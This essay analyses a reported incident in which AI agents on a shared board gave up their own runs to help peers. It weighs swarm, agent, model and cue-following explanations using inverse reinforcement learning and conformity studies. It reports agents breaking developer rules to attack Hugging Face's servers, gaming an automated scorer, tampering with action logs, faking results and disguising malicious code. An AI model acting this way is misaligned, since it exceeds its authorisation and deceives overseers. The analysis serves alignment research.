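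The two models may also have learned the same habit separately. OpenAI trains its frontier models with the collaboration tool, and it found improvised collaboration in the training of several models, including the research model. This is a good explanation of why Sol joined in, but it changes the view from one model with a goal of looking after its copies to two models that each tend to help the agents around them.

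The published accounts don't say which model each volunteer ran on, so it is also unclear whether any Sol agent made a sacrifice. Even if all seven volunteers in the table of cases ran on the research model, that would prove little, because seven agents picked at random from the board would all have run on it almost half the time.

### What the training rewarded and what the model pursued

Even if OpenAI rewarded agents for their team's total, it wouldn't follow that the model's goal is a high total. In the example with five copies, a policy of trying to raise the total would score four points. So would a policy of helping any teammate that asks, or of obeying whichever agent is in charge, as long as the requests are sensible. Training based only on rewards can't distinguish between these policies, and they lead to different behaviour only when someone makes a bad request.

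The aftermath of the incident makes it unlikely that the model was pursuing its own future through its copies, which is one version of the model view. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. This would have been a disaster for a model with that aim, which would also have had a strong reason to worry about people finding out. Yet Wijk and colleagues found that agents reasoned constantly about fooling the automated scorer but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from humans.

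A more modest version of the view is still defensible, in which training left all the copies willing to give up a run for their teammates. That willingness is in the weights, so it belongs to the model as a habit belongs to a person. In July, it served the project that an agent happened to find on the board. An experiment could separate the willingness from what it serves by asking an agent to give up its run for teammates it knows are its copies, and then for teammates it knows run on another company's model. If it agreed equally often, shared weights would explain why the copies had the same habit, but not whom they were willing to help.

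## The view that the agents followed cues and instructions

The July sacrifices may not even require a willingness to help teammates. A model that has learned to do roughly what it is told would help with a bug when asked and end its run when told to. It could do both without having a goal of helping anyone. On this view, EARLY[big] agreed to sacrifice itself because other agents kept telling it to.

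Wijk and colleagues do not rule out this explanation. They write that agents on the board received requests and assignments that they "may have taken to be instructions". One researcher suggested to them that training agents to collaborate could have caused this.

### Trails and messages

An ant that finds food lays a trail of chemicals called pheromones on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add to it, so many ants soon travel to a good source of food, and the trail fades once the food is gone. No ant has to plan the route or know that the colony is hungry. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through marks that individuals leave in a shared environment.

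The July agents first noticed each other through marks of this kind. Before anyone posted a message, some agents saw traces of other agents' downloads in the software service they all used. Habits later spread in a similar way. On 10 July, an agent called 23619E found the board too cluttered and made itself an inbox where others could leave replies. Some hours later, an inbox for another agent appeared, and within about seven minutes a third agent had looked at it and copied the idea.

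Some agents treated the signs on the board as rules to follow. A "HOLD" meant that others should leave something alone. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold, but kept to it anyway. Another had got into a cloud service, saw no hold against using it, and seems to have concluded that it was free to look around. After agents began signing their messages, one of them wondered whether it should verify a signature, ran the script without doing so, and reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation. It acted on the appearance of authority without knowing whether the authority was real.

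Sacrifice could work the same way. A worker ant helps its queen reproduce without knowing it, because it responds to signals in ways that usually have that result. This also makes ants easy to exploit, and some beetles get ants to feed them by imitating the ants' signals. If training had taught a model to do its part of a larger job on request, the model might have responded to a recruiter in July even though no larger job existed and complying meant giving up its own pass.

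But many messages on the board included reasons, which a pheromone trail can't do. About 25,000 of the roughly 63,000 non-file messages were addressed to particular agents, which makes the board look more like a conversation than a trail. Agents also responded to what a message meant for their own plans. Participation in the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a way in, though this could be either a reaction to a cue or a decision to take an opportunity. When an analysis agent labelled the motives of 100 agents, only 25 had mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all were interested in the scorer, so most seem to have joined the attack because they wanted something there.

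### Giving in to peers

*AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports two other possible mechanisms suggested by Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University who studies cooperation and solidarity. Neither requires a goal of helping. The first is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so an agent may eventually give in when others keep pressing it. The second is that models may reproduce the many human accounts of solidarity and self-sacrifice in their training data. Rubin also mentions team training, and stresses that all of these are hypotheses.

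Experiments show that models defer to other models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' 13.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Even meaningless groups, "Blue" and "Green", had an effect. The July agents called each other "peers" and "the collective", so they may have been especially open to each other's influence.

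The effect is small, though, and reasoning weakens it. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to peers with no group label fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and most of the difference between groups disappeared. The volunteers in July also reasoned before they agreed, some at length.

A model may give in to a repeated claim even when the claim isn't attributed to a peer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small models a question and then showed them six unattributed lines asserting the same wrong answer. The models dropped 66.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 per cent when they were only asked to double-check. They dropped 57.4 per cent when the lines were attributed to numbered people and 79.4 per cent when they were attributed to a panel of experts. If the July agents worked like this, much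 of the effect of "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW" may have come from the text itself, regardless of which agent posted it.

Hu and Qu also found that models rarely mentioned the pressure when they explained why they had changed their answer. In its published reasoning, EARLY[big] gave its own poor prospects as the reason for agreeing and didn't mention the messages urging it to agree. It could have come up with that reason after the messages had already persuaded it. But the models Hu and Qu tested were far smaller than the ones in July, and Hu and Qu measured their answers directly, without letting them reason first.

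Other research suggests which agents would be most easily influenced. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes earlier work in which models conformed more when more peers agreed, when those peers sounded confident and when the model itself was unsure. EARLY[big] fits this pattern well, because several agents urged it on and it thought its prospects were only "maybe" near zero. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), lower-status agents were more likely to go along with harmful requests from higher-status agents. Nobody had appointed the coordinators on the July board, but other agents may have treated them as superiors.

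Models sometimes obey even when they think an order is wrong. CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* describes an AI version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which researchers told volunteers to give a stranger what seemed to be electric shocks. Nearly 80 per cent of the AI models gave a simulated fatal shock when instructed to, though they later judged this immoral. The models were told to harm someone else, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would obey an order to give up its own run.

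Deferring to peers can also be sensible. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often models kept a right answer when their peers were wrong and how often they accepted a right answer from peers after making a mistake. Instructions to rely more on their own answers made models reject good advice along with bad. An agent that had been stuck for days had good reason to listen to hundreds of others, so its agreement alone doesn't show that it obeyed blindly.

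### Borrowed stories

Some of the agents' language clearly comes from human writing. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its budget, although it has no body. The term "permadeath" comes from video games, and the idea of one member dying so that the rest can live is much older. A model that continues a story about a doomed team might produce a volunteer because such stories usually have one.

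But human writing is also full of deserters, hagglers and people who let others do the work, so we still need to explain why the agents so often acted like the volunteers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports on games in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, contributed about 90 per cent of the time, while models in OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which were built to reason, averaged only about 40 per cent. These are older models, but all of them learned from vast amounts of human text, so training on stories of solidarity doesn't guarantee that a model will act the same way.

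The agents may have taken their words from the stories, while something else determined whether they volunteered. A soldier's last letter may borrow phrases from other soldiers' letters, but those phrases don't explain why the soldier went to war. Similarly, we learn little from "gut says" about why KAM1196A agreed, especially since it went on to overrule its gut.

### Pressure or benefit

If agents only follow cues, their sacrifices should depend on who asks, how often and in what words, and little on whether the information would help three other agents or three hundred. The size of the benefit should matter a great deal if agents care about their peers, or if training has taught them to raise the team's total.

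The recruiters' successes fit the first prediction. KAM1196A first agreed because it "should obey collective", and mentioned the value of the information only after it had tried to delay. The permadeath agent noted that it had an "explicit yes", and EARLY[big] agreed after other agents told it to "GO".

The timing also supports the view that agents followed cues. After the first wave, agents largely stopped leaving scripts for the scorer until PHASEONE[big] sent out recruiters. In between, the board still had very little information about the scorer, so another test would presumably have been just as useful, but nobody was asking for one. However, agents may also have stopped because the early scripts had revealed so little, and started again when the recruiters offered better ones.

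The first volunteers are harder to explain this way because nobody recruited them. They took up 49903's post about leaving scripts, in at least one case because it would help their peers. Even if the post was itself a cue, the board was full of other suggestions, and no agent could have acted on all of them. Defenders of the cue view still have to explain why an agent followed one suggestion and ignored the rest, and one possible answer is that the agent wanted to help the others.

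Agent 49903, which deleted its own script, also fits this view poorly. No published message pressed it to go ahead, so we can't tell whether it would have resisted a recruiter. But its reasoning shows that an agent in July could decide whether to take a risk by weighing the likely results, without waiting for instructions.

The later cases are difficult to interpret because the most insistent messages also described the largest benefits. ARVO36861B's message to KAM1196A contained both the plea to honour its promise and the claim about saving hundreds. Separating the effect of insistence from that of the expected benefit would take a test in which some agents get a polite request that would help hundreds and others get an insistent demand that would help three. Nobody has reported such a test, and OpenAI has locked away the research model.

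### The instructions the agents ignored

The agents broke OpenAI's rule that they use only the specified flaw, and many knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Anyone who explains the sacrifices as obedience has to explain why the agents obeyed a stranger's message on an improvised board over the developer's rules.

Perhaps agents give more weight to instructions that are recent and relevant to their current task. The developer's rules came once, at the start of a run that could last for days, while messages on the board kept arriving and were often about what the agent was doing at that moment. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) provides some evidence that an immediate authority can override a rule. In its experiments, a manager's authorisation sharply reduced compliance in all the models tested. The effect of a rule's wording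 varied much more between models. Grok and DeepSeek models largely stopped complying when the rule was worded less strongly than a command, but GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, followed it almost regardless of the verb.

Agents may also have taken their peers' behaviour as permission. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits the idea that agents copy each other, but the agent also gave the impossibility of its task as a reason, which matters only to an agent that still wants to pass. Agents may therefore have taken cues from the board about how to pursue a goal they already had. That would explain why they readily accepted help with cheating and ignored the rule against it, but not why some gave up their chance of passing.

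### The dispute over human terms

The reports on the incident set off an argument about anthropomorphism, or describing non-human things as if they were human. Homeland Security News Wire's *Artificial Altruism* calls the argument a "full-blown culture war", and also describes agents helping one another "in an altruistic fashion". On LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, treats the agents' behaviour as loyalty in its title, but warns that the published quotations may be cherry-picked.

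Researchers are also divided over describing agents in human terms. Soffer and colleagues write of agents "bravely dying for the collective", while Hu and Qu say they use "conformity" only for measurable changes in a model's answers. Rubin, who studies solidarity among people, warns against assuming that agents have human emotions or a genuine sense of solidarity.

Human terms are useful when they lead us to expect something we can check. If we call an agent loyal, we expect it to keep helping its own side when an outsider offers it something better. "Bravely" implies something about fear that nobody has checked, and "dying" suggests a much greater loss than the end of one run of a model that remains unchanged. A reader who takes these words literally could easily overestimate what EARLY[big] thought it was giving up.

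Avoiding human terms altogether is hard, because "obeyed" and "gave in to pressure" are human terms too, and *obedience* calls for the same caution as *altruism*. People who obey an order can understand it, resent it or hope to be rewarded for it, but a sceptic who says that EARLY[big] merely obeyed doesn't mean to claim any of that.

### Cue-followers can still serve a goal

The fourth view, that the volunteers merely followed cues, conflicts with the idea that each volunteer wanted to help, but it is compatible with a goal that belonged to the swarm or the model. Similarly, when a trail to food is blocked, ants find another way and the colony keeps eating, although no ant is trying to feed the colony. If we say that the colony has a goal, it pursues that goal through the ants' simple responses.

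However, the comparison with ants gives only limited support to the idea that the swarm has a goal. Ants' responses to signals have evolved over a very long time, and colonies whose workers responded badly tended to leave fewer descendants. The board's conventions were a few days old at most, and no similar process had made it likely that following a message would help the swarm. The usefulness of a message therefore depended on the agent that wrote it.

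Some of those agents had their own reasons. PHASEONE[big], which sent out the recruiters, believed that it was poisoned and needed a way to get past the scorer. If PHASEONE[big] mainly wanted to pass and the volunteers mainly did as they were told, some agents could have given up their runs without any agent caring about the group.

That combination can't explain the first volunteers, who had no recruiter, and PHASEONE[big] may also have wanted to help the others. But it could explain why EARLY[big] gave up its run despite its large budget. A recruiter that wanted quick results would have had little reason to consider what else EARLY[big] could have done for the group.

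## Why behaviour alone does not show whose goal it was

Each of the four views can explain why EARLY[big] agreed to end its run. A complete record of its actions might not settle which view is right, because agents with different goals can act in exactly the same way. A simple model shows how easily this happens.

### Caring and obeying in one inequality

Suppose an agent agrees to a sacrifice when

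λ*B* + μ*D* > *c*

Here *c* is the chance of passing that the agent believes it would give up, and *B* is the number of extra passes it expects the others to get. *D* is the strength of the instruction, from 0 (nobody asked) to 1 (an insistent demand). The weight λ (*w* in the lottery example) measures how much the agent cares about another agent's pass compared with its own, and μ measures how readily it obeys.

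If 300 other agents each gain one percentage point, *B* is 3. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing then agrees if λ is above about 0.007, so it could agree even if it valued its own pass almost 150 times as highly as anyone else's. An agent with a 60 per cent chance needs a λ above 0.2. Obedience alone could explain both sacrifices, even though the second looks like much better evidence of concern for others. An agent with a λ of zero agrees in each case as long as μ*D* is above 0.6.

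Refusals narrow the range of possible λ only somewhat. Agent 49903 put the risk of its script at perhaps over 20 per cent and the benefit to itself at under 5, so it would have given up roughly 15 percentage points. If its test would have brought the others three extra passes, its refusal suggests a λ below about 0.05. KAM1196A agreed to a test that would supposedly save hundreds. If it expected 100 extra passes and thought it was giving up a 50 per cent chance, it needed a λ above only 0.005. These benefits are invented, but the examples show that the same modest level of concern could explain both the refusal and the sacrifice. Obedience could also explain both, since a recruiter pressed KAM1196A and nobody pressed 49903.

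The two weights are even harder to separate when pressure and benefit rise together, as they did in the recruiters' messages. If *B* is always three times *D*, the left side becomes (3λ + μ)*D*. An agent with a λ of 0.2 and no obedience then behaves exactly like one with a μ of 0.6 and no concern for others, no matter how many messages they answer.

A group agent could also produce the same acts. A swarm that valued every member's pass equally would go ahead whenever *B* was greater than *c*, as if λ were 1. With a *B* of 3, it would sacrifice both the agent with a 2 per cent chance and the one with a 60 per cent chance. It would differ from a mildly caring individual only when the cost was between λ*B* and *B*. A model trained on its team's total score would also act as if λ were 1, so we couldn't tell even from an exact value of λ whether the goal belonged to the swarm or the model. To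 tell, we would need to know whose passes the agent counted in *B*.

### Goals and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward that is always zero makes every behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour most clearly better than the alternatives, but the observer supplies that criterion, so the answer does not come from the behaviour alone.

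Watching for longer doesn't remove the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can't identify the reward even with perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment. It helps to see an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with different degrees of patience.

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent as a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into the behaviour we observe, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

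EARLY[big] may have wanted the board to succeed and planned sensibly. But it would have acted the same way if it had wanted the board to fail and always chosen the worst means to that end, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Or it may have wanted nothing and had a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. The reversed explanation is barely longer than the sensible one, because it adds only the two minus signs. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing may even be shorter, because it needs to describe only the agent's behaviour. The sensible explanation must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and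 how large they are.

This last step is weaker than the rest, because program lengths depend on the programming language and the argument that sensible explanations are complicated is mostly qualitative. That argument is also about people, whose many biases are hard to describe. An AI agent's mistakes might follow a simpler pattern, but the reversed explanation would still be a problem.

In July, the agents' mistakes strongly affected what they did. Hundreds of agents had access to the right answer but spent days on other things instead of submitting it. They expected the scorer to reject it, so their behaviour suggests that they cared a great deal about passing. An observer who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would naturally conclude from the same behaviour that they didn't care.

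People can infer one another's goals because they share assumptions about what reasonable behaviour looks like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". We can make similar assumptions about trained models. A model that consistently chose the worst means to its ends would have scored badly in training, so we can set aside the idea that EARLY[big] was an incompetent saboteur. But this doesn't help us choose between the four views, because all of them are compatible with a competent agent.

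### Inferring goals from a group

With several agents, what each one does also depends on what it expects from the others. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two hunters who can each go after a stag or a hare. We see both hunt stag and assume that neither could do better by switching alone. Both of the following games fit this behaviour and assumption. The table gives one hunter's rewards, and the other hunter's are the same with the roles swapped.

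| This hunter | The other hunter | Reward in game 1 | Reward in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Stag | 0 | 2 |
| Hare | Hare | −1 | −10 |

In game 1, each hunter does best by going after the stag whatever the other does. In game 2, a hunter can abandon a partner without losing any reward, but the partner's reward then falls from 2 to −1. If they always hunt stag together, we cannot tell which game they are playing.

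The cooperation on the board doesn't show whose goal it was either. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, but we can't tell whether the agents would have kept contributing if others had stopped, because that hardly happened in July.

Freihaut and Ramponi can infer more by assuming that agents choose somewhat randomly but favour better options. How often an agent takes each option is then evidence of how much it prefers one to another. But the method can require an enormous amount of data. In one of their results, the upper limit on the number of samples required grows with the number of combinations of choices. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 combinations, and 20 agents have more than a million. Nobody could apply the method to 1,200 agents without grouping them or assuming that many of them are alike.

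An observer can learn more by intervening. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as a wildlife ranger and a poacher. If the ranger always patrols the same way, the poacher's behaviour shows only how the poacher responds to that patrol. The paper proves that in some games, no amount of such data guarantees that the ranger can find a near-optimal strategy. Its method instead chooses patrols based on what the poacher's response will reveal. The ranger's remaining loss after *K* rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

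The method assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The λ and μ model has this form, so we can borrow the idea. If the agent's choices are slightly random, the log-odds that it agrees to a sacrifice are

η(λ*B* + μ*D* − *c*)

where η measures how consistently it picks the option it prefers. If an agent agrees to the same request 73 per cent of the time, we learn that the whole expression is about 1, but this is a single equation with three unknowns. Three well-chosen requests are enough to solve it, as these invented results show.

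| Extra passes for others (*B*) | Strength of instruction (*D*) | Believed cost (*c*) | How often the agent agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 27% |

The first two rows show that a demand raises the log-odds by 1. The third row then gives η = 10, so λ and μ must both be 0.1. We could have separated concern from obedience by asking an agent to help when nobody pressed it, and by pressing it when nobody would benefit. The July records contain few cases of either kind. The result would still depend on the assumptions that agents choose in this slightly random way and that *B*, *D* and *c* cover everything that matters to them.

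### Measuring goal-directedness

We can ask how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards a particular goal, rather than which goal it has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score for this, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Roughly, it measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, possibly with some errors, than by guessing at random. MEG thus quantifies something close to Dennett's intentional stance.

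Suppose an agent receives many requests, each of which would either help the board or harm it. A random guess about whether it will accept a request is right half the time. If the agent accepts every helpful request and refuses every harmful one, assuming that it wants the board to succeed lets us predict all its choices, and it scores the maximum of 1 bit per choice. If it chooses in the board's favour 80 per cent of the time, the score is

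0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

An agent whose choices have nothing to do with the board's success scores zero.

Any measure of this kind has to deal with the trivial answer that the system's goal was to do exactly what it did. MEG can avoid this by considering only outcomes other than the system's own actions, such as how many agents pass. Its score doesn't change if we multiply all the rewards by ten, and it is zero for anything the system can't influence.

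That last property is a problem in July because the check the agents were trying to fool didn't exist, so a score calculated from the real situation would be zero for this goal. We would have to calculate the score from what the agents believed about their situation, so we would first need to know those beliefs.

We could compare the scores for several possible goals, such as an agent's own pass, passes for everyone on the board and passes for copies of the same model. But most agents on the board were copies of one model, so the scores for the last two goals would be nearly equal. The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* were also small and covered simple decision problems rather than swarms. The paper suggests applying the measure to a neural network's internal states, which might help distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour.

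### What the written reasoning adds

The July agents' chains of thought supply some of the missing information. They are most useful for *c*, the believed cost, because without them we wouldn't know how EARLY[big] and 49903 judged their own chances. They also make some of the stranger explanations less likely. For example, an agent that secretly wanted the board to fail would have had no obvious reason to tell itself that a test had high value to many.

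They are less useful for judging how much each motive counted. An agent called JAN183411, the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, hoped to find other agents' records of its exact task. It added that the records might contain new ideas and that, with its large budget, it could "help broader ecosystem". It gave selfish and unselfish reasons together and didn't say whether either would have been enough. The analysis agent that labelled the motives of 100 attackers also tried to identify each one's main motive. It chose understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30, but Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

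The agents had some reason to be candid in their reasoning. At least 20 per cent of those in the transcripts clearly wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. One asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI also tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which gives models less incentive to make them look good. Agents were sometimes plainly dishonest in what they wrote for others to read. One labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "isolated diagnostics". A recruiter's private reasoning would therefore be stronger evidence of what it believed than its claim that a test would save hundreds.

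About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain commands or results that an agent had faked. This tampering is less worrying than it may seem, because the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests and involved commands rather than reasoning. The researchers can't rule out subtler cases.

Even candid reasoning can be wrong about what caused a decision. Hu and Qu found that much smaller models can change their answers under pressure and then leave the pressure out of their explanations. To check this, someone could restart an agent just before it decides, with part of its reasoning or messages changed. If EARLY[big] still agreed after its remark about its own prospects was changed to "we will probably pass", the remark would have had little to do with the decision. If it refused after "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW" was deleted from the messages, the pressure would have mattered, whether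 or not the reasoning mentioned it. Nobody has reported such a check on the July agents.

### What each view predicts

The four views make different predictions if we change one thing at a time. In the table, the individual view assumes that agents care a little about whoever they are working with, and the model view assumes that the model looks after its own copies.

| What changes | The swarm's goal | Each agent's own goals | The model's goal | Cues and instructions |
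|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer has more to lose | Little change until the loss exceeds the group's gain | Fewer agree, even if the group would gain overall | Little change until the loss exceeds the copies' gain | Little change |
| The others gain more | More agree | More agree | More agree | Little change |
| Requests become more insistent, with no new information | Little change | Little change | Little change | More agree |
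| The teammates who benefit run on another model | Little change | Little change | Fewer agree | Little change |
| Those who benefit are copies that don't belong to the swarm | Fewer agree | Fewer agree if they care only about teammates | Little change | Little change if the request is the same |

The most informative request would ask the volunteer to give up a lot, help others even more and come without pressure. Suppose the volunteer gives up a 60 per cent chance of passing and the others gain three extra passes. An agent acting for the swarm or for the model's copies should agree. An agent with a λ of 0.01 should refuse, because it values the three passes at 0.03, far below the 0.6 it would lose. An agent that only follows orders would have no order to follow. Changing who benefits would then distinguish acting for the swarm from acting for the model's copies.

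Some versions of these views would still be hard to tell apart. If training gave every copy a general willingness to help teammates, as the modest version of the model view holds, the agents would behave as the individual view predicts. The two views would then differ on where that willingness came from and whom to credit with it. The swarm's goal and the agents' goals would also look alike if every agent cared about its peers as much as about itself.

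The table leaves out decision theory, which the proposed die test would examine. In that test, the swarm gets help on a roll of one to five only if it would have done a favour on a six. Suppose the swarm gains *V* from the help and loses *f* by doing the favour. Before the roll, a policy of doing the favour is worth 5*V*/6 − *f*/6 on average, which is positive whenever *V* is more than a fifth of *f*.

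After a six, *B* is zero in the λ and μ model, and *D* is close to zero if the message doesn't pressure anyone. In that case, neither concern for peers nor obedience would explain the favour.

The test has to be a one-off. If agents expect another offer, even a purely causal reasoner might do the favour to earn a good reputation. The agents must also believe that the person rolling the die can predict them. Because the help goes to everyone, the test doesn't show whose interests the policy serves. To find out, one version could offer help only to the agent that would do the favour, and another only to the rest of the board. A selfish agent that follows the best policy should do the favour in the first version and refuse in the second.

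### Starving agents and poisoned treasure

The closest existing experiments vary some of these factors in language models, but none tests all the predictions. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models, now outdated, into a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Each agent used up energy every turn and died when it ran out. It could move, collect food, reproduce, share its energy, or attack others and take theirs. The prompt didn't tell agents to survive, but it mentioned that they could "attack and kill" each other.

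In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit a turn, so both would soon die unless one took or received the other's energy. The researchers also ran a version with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows how often five of the models attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
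|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved most like a July volunteer, because it gave away energy it needed without being prompted to. GPT-4o usually did the opposite. Models don't all treat another agent's survival the same way, which weakens the idea that human stories of self-sacrifice are enough to produce volunteers.

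Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks under the "game" prompt as a sign that the original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the sentence about games may have led the model to write a different kind of story. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times under one prompt and once under the other, and a gap at least that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if the prompt made no difference.

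The experiment also shows why we should be careful with the reasons agents write down. The prompt had asked every agent to describe its thoughts and feelings, and before one attack an agent wrote that it had to act "to preserve my existence". If that statement reflected a stable goal, a sentence about a game should not have made much difference.

A second test put an instruction in conflict with survival. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the route was safe, and in the other it crossed poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. No other agent would benefit, so *B* was zero and only obedience could outweigh the danger. On the safe route, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the route crossed poison, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet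 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

An instruction alone was therefore enough to make some models walk into what the prompt described as death. This supports the view that the July agents could have given up their runs without caring about anyone. The two tests also suggest that concern and obedience can vary separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku often shared its energy but usually refused to cross the poison, while GPT-4.1 never shared and always crossed. In the model's terms, Haiku looks high in λ and low in μ, and GPT-4.1 looks the reverse. This is only a hint, because the trials were few and the situations artificial, but it shows how the same model could be tested for both.

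### Choosing which models to save

*Moral Choice and Collective Reasoning*, a student course project by Amangeldi, DellaMaria and colleagues, studied the effects of kinship, numbers and pressure. They told 18 models that a system failure would permanently shut down one of two groups of AI models, and asked which group to save. Each model they tested received 3,213 scenarios, which covered every pair of the 18 models, seven combinations of group sizes and three system prompts.

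Claude models were the most willing to save others at the expense of their own kind, and Grok models the least. Telling a model in its system prompt to be compassionate or to protect itself shifted its choices by 10 to 20 percentage points. Models also tended to favour the larger group more strongly when it was much larger, as we would expect if *B* matters. But they were slightly more likely to save their own kind when the groups were equal than when their own group was larger, which we wouldn't expect from simple concern for numbers or for kin. The researchers suggest that unequal sample sizes or the behaviour of particular models may explain this.

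The project also ran 400 debates between pairs of models that had to agree on whom to save. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 gave up on saving their own kind in 25 to 30 per cent of one-round debates and 40 per cent of seven-round debates. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 kept to that choice in 90 to 100 per cent of debates, regardless of length. A persistent recruiter might therefore succeed with some models and fail with others. However, longer debates contained more arguments as well as more pressure, so, like the July messages, they do not separate the effects of the two.

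The models had nothing at stake in these choices. GPT-5.1 chose to save "1 GPT-5.1 model", but it would have kept running whatever it answered, and it may not have taken the model in the story to be itself. The instructions also did not allow it to refuse and limited its justification to ten words. Amangeldi and colleagues found that models seeking only their own gain in a game about splitting $20 accepted 48.5 per cent of offers when they knew which model they were dealing with and 41.9 per cent when they didn't. But this compares known with unknown partners, so it doesn't show that models favour their own copies.

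A better experiment would give agents real tasks with known pass rates, so that a volunteer gave up a 2 per cent chance of passing in some runs and a 60 per cent chance in others. It would also vary how much the others gained, how insistent the request was, which model the others ran on and whether they belonged to the volunteer's group. Two settings for each of these five factors would give 32 combinations. Running each combination a hundred times would be enough to estimate the average effect of any one factor to within about 3.5 percentage points. The total would be 3,200 runs, far fewer than the tens of thousands that OpenAI started in July.

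## What insects, slime moulds and robots show about sacrifice

A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. The sting makes the colony safer but does nothing for the worker. Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether such deaths benefit the colony, the worker or the worker's genes, and they have had to work out what evidence would settle the question.

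When biologists say that a trait is for something, they mean that natural selection favoured it because it had that effect, not that an animal such as a bee has a purpose in mind. Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, illustrate this with the biologist George Williams's example of worms, which improve the soil as they digest it. A worm's gut evolved because it feeds the worm, so the better soil is a side effect, even if other organisms benefit from it.

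### Hamilton's rule

Selection should quickly remove a tendency to die for others, since those who die leave fewer offspring. Darwin suggested that the tendency could survive through the relatives of those who die, a process biologists call kin selection. W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a rule in 1964.

Suppose a gene makes its carriers help a partner. Helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the partner *b* extra offspring. A carrier always loses *c*, but it gains *b* if its partner also carries the gene. A non-carrier loses nothing and also gains *b* if its partner is a carrier. The gene spreads if carriers do better on average:

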